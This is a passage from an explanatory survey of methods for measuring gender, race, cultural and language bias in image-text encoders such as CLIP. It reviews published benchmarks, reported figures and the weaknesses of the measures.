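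Ramos and colleagues found that such differences in content can change which model looks least biased. They grouped similar PHASE images together and compared 29 CLIP models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. For sports pictures, the rank correlation with overall gender bias was −0.01. Only watermarked pictures had a clear correlation, at 0.59. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since a group could have as few as 100 images, but a model's score for the whole collection doesn't reliably predict its bias on every kind of picture.

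FACET labels people by occupation as well as by gender, skin tone and age, so it can test whether an encoder recognises, for example, female and male doctors equally well. Zhao and colleagues used 52 of its occupations and found that one CLIP model chose the right one 52% of the time. They reported a gap between groups of 11.6, apparently in percentage points. Their formula takes the difference in how often two groups receive each label and averages it over the 52 labels. Those differences can't add up to more than 200 points, so the average can't exceed about 3.8. The reported figure must measure something else, perhaps the gap in accuracy among people who really have each occupation.

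PATA, short for Protected Attribute Tag Association, also shows people in scenes rather than cropped faces, and pairs the scenes with positive and negative descriptions. Scenes are closer to what people search for, but they make it harder to tell whether an encoder is responding to the person or to the surroundings.

### Crime-related and non-human labels

In zero-shot labelling, whoever writes the list of labels decides which mistakes are possible. In *Evaluating CLIP*, an early OpenAI study, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP label 10,000 FairFace pictures. The list had 14 labels for race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP chose a crime-related label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

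Berg and colleagues repeated the test with a different version of CLIP and put "a photo of a" before each label. It is unclear whether the original test used this phrase. The table gives the percentage of each group that received a harmful label.

| Perceived race | Crime-related, Agarwal and colleagues | Crime-related, Berg and colleagues | Non-human, Agarwal and colleagues | Non-human, Berg and colleagues |
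|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 0.2 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The high rate of non-human labels for Black people in the first test almost disappeared in the second. The high rate of crime-related labels for white people remained, but this doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP associates white people with crime. CLIP gives each image the label that matches it most strongly, and *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* reports that it matches white people with the label "white" less strongly than it matches other groups with their own labels. This weaker match may be why CLIP labels white faces "criminal" more often.

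Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the list of candidate labels affects the results by adding one label, "child". Among people aged 10 to 19, the share given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, it hardly changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The encoder and the images were the same, so about half of the harmful labels in the younger group depended on the lack of a more suitable label.

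The probability cut-off for labels can have a similar effect. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and 300 occupations, and kept every label above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

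### Harmful labels in CLIP and BLIP-2

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, used a much longer list of labels, made up of ImageNet's 1,000 object labels plus "people" and "face". Their main test used face crops from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The participants had reported their own age and gender, and the data also included their apparent skin tone. The researchers counted a result as harmful if at least three of the top five labels came from a list of 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach".

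This rule makes high rates likely. Only two labels clearly describe a person, so at least three of the top five must be something else, and monkeys' faces resemble human faces more than most objects do. A picture whose top two labels are "face" and "people" could still count as harmful, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

CLIP and BLIP-2 showed opposite patterns for gender. One version of CLIP gave a harmful result for 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 did so for 33.6% and 45.7%. The age patterns were also opposite. CLIP gave more harmful results for middle-aged and older people, and BLIP-2 gave more for younger people. A finding about gender or age in one model is therefore poor evidence about another.

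In every model, the rate was higher for people with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The average rates were 72.9% and 21.6%, compared with 44.5% and 6.7% for BLIP-2. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 has the larger disparity, because its rate is about seven times as high for the darkest skin as for the lightest. In percentage points, however, BLIP-2's gap of 38 is smaller than the average gap of 51.

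Poor lighting in a single video can't explain all these results, because 245 people had a harmful result in every video of them. Face masks greatly reduced the rate of harmful results in all the models, which suggests that the models were responding to the nose and mouth.

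## Measuring cultural, regional and language bias

Tests of cultural bias group inputs by country, household income or language rather than by gender, race or age. Most of them measure whether a model performs worse on some groups than on others. There is usually a right answer, such as identifying a bar of soap as soap whatever country it comes from, so researchers don't have to decide what an unbiased association would look like.

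A culturally biased encoder usually recognises things less well outside the West, or mistakes them for Western ones. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) describe an encoder trained on English captions that labelled Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada. Encoders trained this way also confused São Paulo's cathedral with the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal.

### Household photographs by country and income

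Dollar Street, a collection from the Gapminder Foundation, has 38,479 photographs of 289 kinds of household item in 63 countries, and includes each household's monthly income. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. Researchers use an encoder to choose a name for each photograph from a list of object names, then compare its accuracy between regions or income levels.

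The University of Michigan's *Biases in large image text AI model favor wealthier Western perspectives* (2023) describes a test of CLIP on Dollar Street. Joan Nwatu, who led the research with Oana Ignat, warned that screening a collection with CLIP could remove pictures from poorer households instead of mislabelled ones. The makers of LAION-400M screened their data this way, using a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.3.

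Pouget and colleagues studied one possible cause, the common practice of training only on English captions. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of data from WebLI, Google's collection of web images: English captions only, captions in all languages, and those same multilingual captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion image-caption pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three training runs.

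| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding a picture's caption (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Naming a photograph's country (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures, so a developer who checks only those two would conclude that the English filter helps. On Dollar Street, the translated data improved overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Accuracy rose for regions such as Africa and South America but fell for North America and Europe, and the gain was larger for poorer households.

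Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE objects were no larger than the variation between training runs, possibly because the test labels were in English. The last row of the table shows a test that doesn't use the text encoder. A simple classifier learns to name the country from the image embeddings, using up to 25 example photographs per country. Both worldwide versions did far better on this test than the English one. Their image encoders had therefore learned more about regional differences, but an encoder that can tell countries apart doesn't necessarily treat them equally well.

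A test can cover many languages without covering many cultures. On Crossmodal-3600, which has captions in 36 languages, the three versions didn't differ significantly when the captions were in English or translated into it. Pouget and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures for the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

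As a compromise, they recommend training on the translated worldwide data and finishing on English. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English matched the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and beat it by 2 points on landmarks (45.9%). A model that switched from English to worldwide data for the last third of its training reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost level with one that used worldwide data throughout, though its ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.4%. This landmark result doesn't support their claim that English-trained models stay behind on culturally diverse tests even after further training on worldwide data.

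According to published notes on the *SigLIP2* paper, the training data for Google's later SigLIP 2 is 90% English and 10% other languages, with 109 languages in all.

### Which faces count as "American" or just "a person"

Cultural defaults also affect how an encoder represents people. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, on photographs of people who had reported their own race. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, which recruited all its participants in the United States.

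One test, adapted from a psychology experiment, compared the faces with eight in-group words, such as "we" and "ours", and eight out-group words, such as "they" and "other". White faces were closer than Asian faces to the in-group words in all three models, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.64. The other comparisons were less consistent. In CLIP, there was no difference between white and Black faces (−0.01). In SLIP, Latino faces were closer than white faces to the in-group words (−0.49).

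Phrases that mention America are better evidence, because "we" could refer to any group. In all three models, "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian and Latino faces than to white ones, with effect sizes above 1. CLIP and BLIP also placed white faces farther than other faces from "a photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally". Wolfe and Caliskan link this to surveys in which people saw white Americans as less egalitarian. A simpler explanation is that the phrase mentions race, and captions that mention race may more often accompany pictures of people who aren't white.

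BLIP, which can also answer questions about a picture, answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 96.7% of white people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to guide an image generator towards "an American person", starting from each photograph. The skin became up to 35% brighter for Black people, but also 15.7% brighter for white people, so some of the change would probably have happened whatever the person's race.

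They also ranked the faces by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state. CLIP's top results followed the census fairly closely ($R^2$ = 0.74) but overrepresented Black and Asian people. They attribute the excess to biases in how people describe places, but it could also come from the collection, which they had balanced so that each of the four groups made up a quarter of it. A model with no information about a state would return about 25% from each group, which is far more Black and Asian people than most states have.

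*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), also by Wolfe and Caliskan, tests whether CLIP embeddings encode a default kind of person. Linguists call a word unmarked if it covers the ordinary case, as "lion" does beside "lioness". The test compares each FairFace photograph with the caption "a photo of a person" and with seven captions that name a race. A face counts as unmarked if its photograph has the highest cosine similarity with the plain caption. By this measure, 47.9% of white faces were unmarked, compared with under 17% of faces in every other group and under 1.5% of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces. In a similar test with gender captions, 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women were unmarked.

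A face can match "person" better than a race caption either because "person" fits well or because the race caption fits badly, and CLIP is known to match white people only weakly with "white". The good fit and the bad fit could have the same cause, since English captions may rarely mention that someone is white. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, found that blended faces more closely associated with "white" also tended to be more closely associated with "person", which fits the idea of a white default. This default can carry over into generated images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a finding that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" most resemble light-skinned Western men.

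Associations with particular countries seem to depend more on the model. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the country each model associated most closely with FairFace faces for five positive traits. For white faces, the countries were Brazil and Argentina in OpenCLIP and all European in BLIP-2. For Black faces, the country was nearly always Ethiopia in both models.

### The same query in several languages

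People who type the same search in English, Hindi and Turkish may see different faces. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited four multilingual models of the CLIP type in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Slovenian, Hindi, Xhosa, Turkish, Farsi and Finnish. The models became multilingual in different ways:

- M-CLIP keeps CLIP's image encoder. Its new text encoder learned to give a translated caption the same embedding that CLIP gives the English original.
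- NLLB-CLIP takes its text encoder from NLLB, Meta's translation model, and learned from captions machine-translated into 201 languages.
- CAPIVARA-CLIP adapts a version of OpenCLIP with machine-written captions, translated into languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa.
- SigLIP 2 learned from captions in many languages from the start, and its developers filtered the data to reduce bias.

Some of these models are already in everyday use. Immich, a photo-search program, recommends NLLB models to people who search mainly in a language other than English.

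The auditors used 10,954 FairFace photographs, balanced by race and gender, and 4,934 images from PATA. The captions were about crime, warmth ("a photo of a friendly person") and agency, meaning power and status ("a photo of a powerful person"). OpenAI's o3 model translated the captions, and the auditors checked only a few of the translations.

Their measure is called max skew, but it isn't the logarithmic measure from the previous section. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the mean cosines of two groups with a caption, then

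$$\text{Skew}(A,B)=\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{\min(|p_A|,\,|p_B|)}$$

For race, the score is an average over all pairs of groups. Mean cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 give a skew of 0.09, while 0.03 and 0.01 give a skew of 2, although both pairs differ by 0.02. A model or language with low cosines overall can therefore look extremely biased. The highest scores in the audit are above 17, which this formula can produce only if one group's mean is close to zero.

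According to the published abstract, every model has a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline, so multilingual training did not reduce bias. The preprint gives detailed figures for three of the models. Their FairFace scores with English captions are below, each followed in brackets by the score of an English model of the same listed size.

| Measure | M-CLIP | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP |
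|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, crime | 0.87 (0.23) | 0.07 (1.19) | 1.00 (0.45) |
| Gender, warmth | 0.31 (0.15) | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.31 (0.50) |
| Gender, agency | 0.00 (0.20) | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| Race, crime | 0.40 (5.28) | 2.58 (1.81) | 0.44 (1.64) |
| Race, warmth | 2.24 (0.25) | 4.49 (0.22) | 2.74 (0.37) |
| Race, agency | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.05 (0.59) | 0.02 (0.08) |

Each model has a higher gender skew than its baseline on at least one measure, but only four of the nine gender scores went up. The clearest increase is for race and warmth, where all three models scored at least seven times as high as their baselines. These figures need caution because the preprint is inconsistent. NLLB-CLIP's 2.58 is a race and crime score in the full table of languages, a gender and agency score in the summary table, and a gender and crime score in the text. The audit is a good reason not to assume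 that multilingual training makes a model fairer, but it doesn't show that it always makes bias worse.

Al Sahili and colleagues also report that languages with strong grammatical gender increase every kind of bias. Grammatical agreement is a plausible mechanism that has little to do with stereotypes. In the Spanish caption "una foto de una persona deshonesta" (a photo of a dishonest person), the adjective has a feminine ending because the noun "persona" is feminine. If such endings mostly accompany pictures of women in the training data, the caption may be closer to women's faces in the embedding space for that reason alone. The effect would vary from word to word, because some adjectives, such as "amenazante" (threatening), have the same form for both genders.

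But the evidence for the increase itself is weak. For NLLB-CLIP, the preprint's text gives an average gender and crime skew of 2.82 in Spanish, French and Slovenian, and 3.11 in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender. Based on the FairFace scores in its table, the averages would be 0.83 for the first group and 0.32 for the second, and most of that difference comes from Slovenian.

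Shared encoders can also carry stereotypes into a language without grammatical gender. An encoder that serves many languages places translations close together, so a Turkish word for "nurse" can pick up the female association of the English word. The abstract reports this transfer in NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2, but little of it in "loosely coupled" encoders. The preprint puts M-CLIP among the safer models, but M-CLIP is an odd example of loose coupling because its text encoder was trained to reproduce CLIP's English embeddings.

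The audit also found that CAPIVARA-CLIP's biases were largest in the languages it was built for. On FairFace, its gender and crime skew was highest in Xhosa (1.22) and its race and crime skew was highest in Hindi (3.84), but both were fairly low in Portuguese (0.44 and 0.24). SigLIP 2 had lower skews for warmth and agency, but it kept the crime associations found in English and strengthened them in Xhosa.

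### Tests built for one society

Translating an English test can change what it measures. English has the single word "dishonest", but the audit's Turkish caption uses "dürüst olmayan", literally "not being honest", and its Portuguese caption for "untrustworthy" uses "não confiável", or "not trustworthy". *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models* describes how these models tend to choose positive captions even when the correct one contains a negation. A model that ignores the "not" would treat the two opposite captions as nearly the same, so the test would detect little bias even if the model were biased.

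A translated list also keeps the social groups of the country where the original was written. FairFace has a single category for Indian people, so a test based on it can't detect bias about caste. Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025) add in *IndiCASA* that caste stereotypes depend on context. A sentence about a luxurious mansion fits the stereotypes of both Brahmins and Kshatriyas, two high-ranking groups, but one about eating only vegetarian food fits Brahmins better. A fixed list of "high-caste" words would miss this difference.

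IndiCASA has 2,575 English sentences about caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status in India. Language models wrote variations on sentences from an earlier Indian dataset, and language experts and social scientists then corrected or removed them. "The Dalit family lived in a small, cramped hut" counts as a stereotype, because Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. A version of the sentence that puts the family in a luxurious mansion counts as an anti-stereotype.

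Ordinary sentence encoders separated the two kinds of sentence poorly, since a pair may differ by only one word. Santhosh and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to move them apart, and used it to test language models. A model fills the gap in a sentence such as "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion", and the encoder checks whether the result has a higher cosine with a known stereotype or a known anti-stereotype. If a share $p$ of the completions are stereotypes, the bias score is

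$$200\times|p-0.5|$$

The score is 0 for an even split and 100 if every completion falls on one side. Any encoder errors directly affect the score.

Seven open language models had overall scores between 11 and 24. Most of them scored highest on disability, where scores ranged from 17 to 50. But nearly all the disability results are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on only about 24 completions. With so few completions, a model with no preference would score about 16 on average by chance.

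## How far the measurements can be trusted

A measure should give the same result when repeated, agree with other measures of the same thing, and measure what it is meant to measure. Researchers check repeatability far more often than the other two. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, reviewed 17 influential papers that propose measures of abstract social concepts in text. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measure was stable, though this was mostly agreement between human annotators. Only one showed that its measure agreed with an independent one, and none fully ruled out that its measure was tracking something else, such as topic or writing style.

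### Repeating the association tests

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran four tests derived from WEAT on the language models ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Two of the tests were SEAT and CEAT. The third, by Tan and Celis, uses SEAT's templates but takes the embedding of the word instead of the whole sentence. The fourth, the log probability bias score, compares the probabilities that BERT gives to words that could fill a gap in a sentence, and uses no cosines.

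The original SEAT code contained a bug that made it retrieve ELMo's embeddings of characters instead of words. Fixing it raised ELMo's effect from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects, from −0.38 to 1.38 for male and female names with career and family, and from −0.38 to 0.37 for European and African American names. The bug was the main reason ELMo had looked almost free of stereotypes, and it may also explain some of SEAT's erratic p-values. Tan and Celis had built on the same code, so their ELMo results were wrong too.

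The bug doesn't explain all the differences. BERT's SEAT effect for career and family changed from −0.34 to 1.05, which seems too large a change for Husse and Spitz to call the BERT results slightly different. They attribute the differences to cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model.

CEAT was the easiest to reproduce, at least for ELMo, where the effect for European and African American names was 0.46 instead of 0.47. For European American men and African American women, however, BERT's effect fell from 0.98 to 0.54 and GPT-2's changed from −0.19 to 0.48. The sign change in GPT-2 seems to come from compound words such as "fried-chicken", which Husse and Spitz kept as an attribute but Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken".

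The probability test was very sensitive to its word lists. Its effect for flowers and insects was 0.41 with a short list and 0.09 with the full one. Keeping the short list's nouns instead of converting them to adjectives raised the effect to 0.63.

### Whether the tests agree

Husse and Spitz also correlated the scores that different methods gave the same model on eight tests, covering gender, race, disability and some harmless associations.

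| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT with sentence and with word embeddings | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT with sentence embeddings and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| SEAT with word embeddings and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

With only eight points, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and seven of the 15 correlations are. The methods agree well for ELMo but poorly for BERT. On the test of European American men and African American women, BERT scored −0.53 with sentence embeddings and 1.49 with word embeddings, even though the model and the type of template were the same. Using only one of the two methods would have led to the opposite conclusion from using only the other.

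Across the experiments, sentence embeddings gave smaller effects and fewer significant ones than embeddings of the word itself, partly because a sentence embedding also represents the template, which can hide the effect of the word. Audits of commercial encoders could therefore miss bias, since these encoders often return only one embedding per text. But none of the five models tested was trained contrastively to compare sentences, so the problem may be smaller in encoders that were.

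Results also depend on the words and contexts a test uses. A name can suggest age and religion as well as race, so Husse and Spitz recommend words such as "woman" for gender tests, and use names for race only because good single-word alternatives are lacking. They found that templates tended to give larger effects, while Reddit comments gave significant effects more often, and that neither was clearly better. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context. On that view, two tests can disagree without either being faulty, but when they do, neither supports a general claim that a model is or isn't biased.

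### How clothing and colour can pass for gender

Tests can also agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature. Li and colleagues explain the problem by splitting an embedding into a part $c$ for the concept of interest and a part $z$ for everything else. The cosine between two texts is then

$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\lVert c_1\rVert^2+\lVert z_1\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert c_2\rVert^2+\lVert z_2\rVert^2}}$$

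Suppose two articles take opposite sides on a policy, so that $c$ is 1 for one and −1 for the other, while their shared topic gives both a $z$ of 3. Their cosine is (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.8, so the articles look very similar even though they disagree about the policy. This can happen even when training determines the cosine uniquely.

The two parts are harder to separate than the formula implies. Li and colleagues tested a measure of gratitude in online comments and found that topic explained 78% of the variation in its scores. But they represented topic by the words in each comment, which presumably include "thanks", a word that a measure of gratitude ought to respond to.

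The same difficulty arises with gender in photographs. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict perceived gender from COCO photographs after removing most of each picture. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture of a woman as more "female" than a random picture of a man. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

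| What the classifier receives | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8 |
| The average red, green and blue values | 58.0 |

A silhouette still shows hair length and the outline of clothes. Average colour helps distinguish men from women because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are in close-ups. Skateboards and ties were among the objects that most suggested a man, and handbags and hair driers were among those that most suggested a woman.

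An encoder could get a bad gender-bias score without responding to gender. Suppose it ranks close-ups first for "a photo of a kind person", and 60% of the close-ups show women, although the collection as a whole has equal numbers of women and men. The top results will be about 60% women, which gives a MaxSkew of ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. The score accurately describes the skew that users see, but it becomes misleading when researchers treat it as a property of the encoder and expect the same skew in another collection.

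### Changing everything except the person

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested how much such features affect the scores. They altered photographs from COCO, FACET, PHASE and MIAP (a labelled part of OpenImages) by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blurring the background or blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects. In a check of 200 altered pictures, people still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

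Strongly blurring the background moved one CLIP version's score on PHASE by 51%, the largest shift among five models of the CLIP type. Even weak blurring moved that score by 43%. Blacking out 10% of objects moved the same model's score by an average of 16.6% across the four collections. Changing the brightness moved scores by less than 3% on three of the collections but by up to 13% on PHASE, the only one where brightness alone predicted gender much better than chance.

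These percentages look more alarming than the scores themselves. According to the appendix of *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, the largest shift raised the average MaxSkew from 0.18 to 0.26. For a single search, that would mean the more common gender had 65% of the top 1,000 places instead of 60%. The two averages imply a rise of 46% rather than the reported 51%, perhaps because of how the paper averages over repeated samples. The study also covered models that answer questions about pictures. One of these answered "yes" more often for women than for men, and the gap went from 0.65 to 1.97 percentage points, a change of 203%.

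Blurring the background raised the skew in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, collection and blur strength. If gendered backgrounds were inflating the scores, blurring them should have lowered the skew. Perhaps the person influences the ranking more when the background is less distinct, in which case the original scores understated the bias.

Blacking out objects lowered the skew in 59 of 60 combinations, which fits the idea of irrelevant features better. But the detected objects include skirts and shoes. A skirt is partly how a person presents their gender, so it is not simply an irrelevant feature. The encoder may also respond to the black patches themselves, since ordinary photographs don't have them.

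Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test collection free of such features, because nobody can label and balance every colour and background. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average shift under these changes, $\Delta$, and suggest combining the two as

$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. They would trust a model with a bias of 0.05 and a shift of 10% more than one with 0.03 and 50%. Their formula agrees only if $\alpha$ is above 2. At $\alpha=1$, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, and the less stable model still wins. Publishing the two numbers separately avoids this arbitrary choice. It warns readers that a score is fragile, but leaves open how much of the score is due to gender. Nor would it show which kinds of picture cause the bias, which can differ from one cluster of images to another.

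### Biased compared with what?

Removing every irrelevant feature would still leave the question of what an unbiased result looks like. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always relative to a reference, and that researchers should state which one they use. Their framework measures how strongly a concept is associated with each group, converts these associations $a_j$ into shares $p_j$, and adds up the differences from the reference shares $q_j$:

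$$p_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k},\qquad \text{bias}=\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$$

The measured bias depends on the reference chosen. Suppose a search for "a nurse" in a collection with equal numbers of men and women returns 80 women and 20 men. If the reference is equal association, the bias is |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|, or 0.6, and the results contain too many women. If the reference is the workforce and 90% of working nurses are women, the bias is 0.2 and the results contain too few women. If the reference is the training data and 80% of its captions about nurses accompany pictures of women, the bias is 0.

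Each of the three verdicts is correct for its own reference, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether training made a stereotype worse should compare the encoder with its training data, but a score of 0 would not mean that the data are acceptable. A comparison with the workforce also needs to specify a country and a year. The formula does not show which group is overrepresented, so anyone publishing a score should state this.

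The skew measure that Geyik and colleagues published in 2019 already includes a reference, the desired share for each group, so Bommasani and Liang go too far when they say that all earlier work neglected the need for one. The main addition in their framework is that the same formula works for texts and embeddings.

Shares work less well for cosines than for counts. Cosines of 0.05 with women and 0.03 with men give women a share of 62.5%. If the embeddings lie in a narrow cone that adds 0.2 to both cosines, the share falls to 52%, although the gap is the same. WEAT would cancel the addition. The published results for "nurse" may reflect this problem. The female share is 87% when calculated from people's judgments of Wikipedia passages, but 61% from GloVe and 57% from averaged BERT embeddings. Comparing the last two with the workforce would make nursing look far less associated with women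 than it is, partly because of the scale. A 50% reference is safer, since equal cosines give equal shares whatever the offset.

### Testing a measure before using it

Bommasani and Liang use eight criteria from the social sciences to decide whether a measure can be trusted, two of which concern reliability. For the version that relies on human judgement, five researchers labelled 40 passages and agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. To test sensitivity, Bommasani and Liang shortened the word lists and changed parts of the formula, one at a time. The rank correlations between the new and original scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.

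The other six concern validity, or whether the measure captures bias at all:

- Face validity asks whether the results are plausible. "Nurse" leaned female and "carpenter" male, as expected. "Librarian" leaned male in Wikipedia, which they explain by the senior library posts that men have historically held.
- Content validity asks whether the formula matches the definition of bias. An earlier measure by Manzini and colleagues fails because it adds a word's cosines with "man" and "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other.
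- Convergent validity asks whether the measure agrees with other trusted ones. They knew of none, so they compared automatic word counts with human judgements, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight occupations. Two of these were "businessman" and "businesswoman", which are hard to get wrong.
- Predictive validity asks whether the scores follow something related, in this case employment.
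- Hypothesis validity asks whether the measure helps to answer research questions, such as whether training amplifies bias.
- Consequential validity asks whether using the measure does any good. HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models, has adopted it, but adoption is not evidence of benefit.

The employment test is the most informative because the new measure could have failed it. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports a correlation of 0.83 between the new measure and gender patterns in employment, using word embeddings trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century. The test also exposed a bad measure, the one by Manzini and colleagues, whose correlation was −0.65. That is in the wrong direction, as one might expect from its faulty formula. But the results don't show that the new measure is the best. Across 104 occupations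 in 2010, its correlation was only 0.42, compared with 0.51 for a measure based on WEAT and 0.63 for another older measure based on cosines.

As with WEAT, a close match with employment may reflect facts about jobs rather than prejudice. The experiments cover only text, so the measure would need new tests before anyone relied on it for images.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer who retrains a model may only need to know whether its bias has grown. Comparing SEAT scores before and after is risky, because further training can change the geometry of the embeddings as well as their associations. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, propose describing each sentence by its cosines with a fixed set of anchor sentences:

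$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\dots,\cos(e(x),e(a_m))\big)$$

Here $e$ gives a sentence's embedding and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the anchors, normally 1,000 neutral sentences about social groups. Each model embeds the anchors itself, so the first number in the list is always the similarity to anchor 1, even if the two models place that anchor in different parts of their embedding spaces.

The method then measures the straight-line distance between these lists. A group's score $B$ is its average distance from negative sentences, such as "This person is unreliable.", minus its average distance from positive ones. The result is the change between the reference model and the retrained one:

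$$\Delta B=B_{\text{retrained}}-B_{\text{reference}}$$

If a group starts at a distance of 2.3 from the negative sentences and 2.0 from the positive ones, $B$ is 0.3. If retraining moves the group towards the negative sentences, changing these distances to 2.1 and 2.2, $B$ becomes −0.1 and $\Delta B$ is −0.4.

To test this, Jeliński and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on harmful and harmless examples, then blended the two versions in different proportions. In 15 of 18 settings, $\Delta B$ correlated significantly with the change in bias or toxicity in the models' written answers. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes. The method distinguished Llama versions that had become more biased on one benchmark from the others with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for a version of SEAT. Gemma's results were much weaker, and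 two of its correlations were close to zero.

Blended models are artificial, so the researchers also trained 21 versions of Llama separately. The correlation on the stereotype test remained strong, at −0.87, but both measures changed in one step as soon as 10% of the training examples were harmful. The method could therefore detect harmful training but not measure how much there had been. It also can't reliably identify which groups were affected. One likely reason is that $B$ does not compare one group with another, so a model that became more negative about everyone would look more biased against each group.

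The shared anchors don't remove every difference in geometry either. If retraining halved all the differences between cosines, every distance would halve, and a $B$ of 0.3 would become 0.15 with no change in which sentences were closer. The experiments used language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, not paired image and text encoders like CLIP, and the method requires access to the hidden states of both models. It also can't detect bias already present in the reference model, because $\Delta B$ is zero if retraining leaves the model's associations unchanged.

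## How training data and model size shape the bias

Researchers have long assumed that encoders learn stereotypes from their training data, but large web datasets have no labels for the people in them. Girrbach and colleagues added these labels to LAION-400M so they could compare the dataset's images and captions with what CLIP models learned from them.

### Counting the people in LAION-400M

An object detector drew a box around each person it found in the 376 million pictures that were still online. Girrbach and colleagues dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. An annotator who checked 200 pictures found no missing or misplaced boxes in 82.5% of them.

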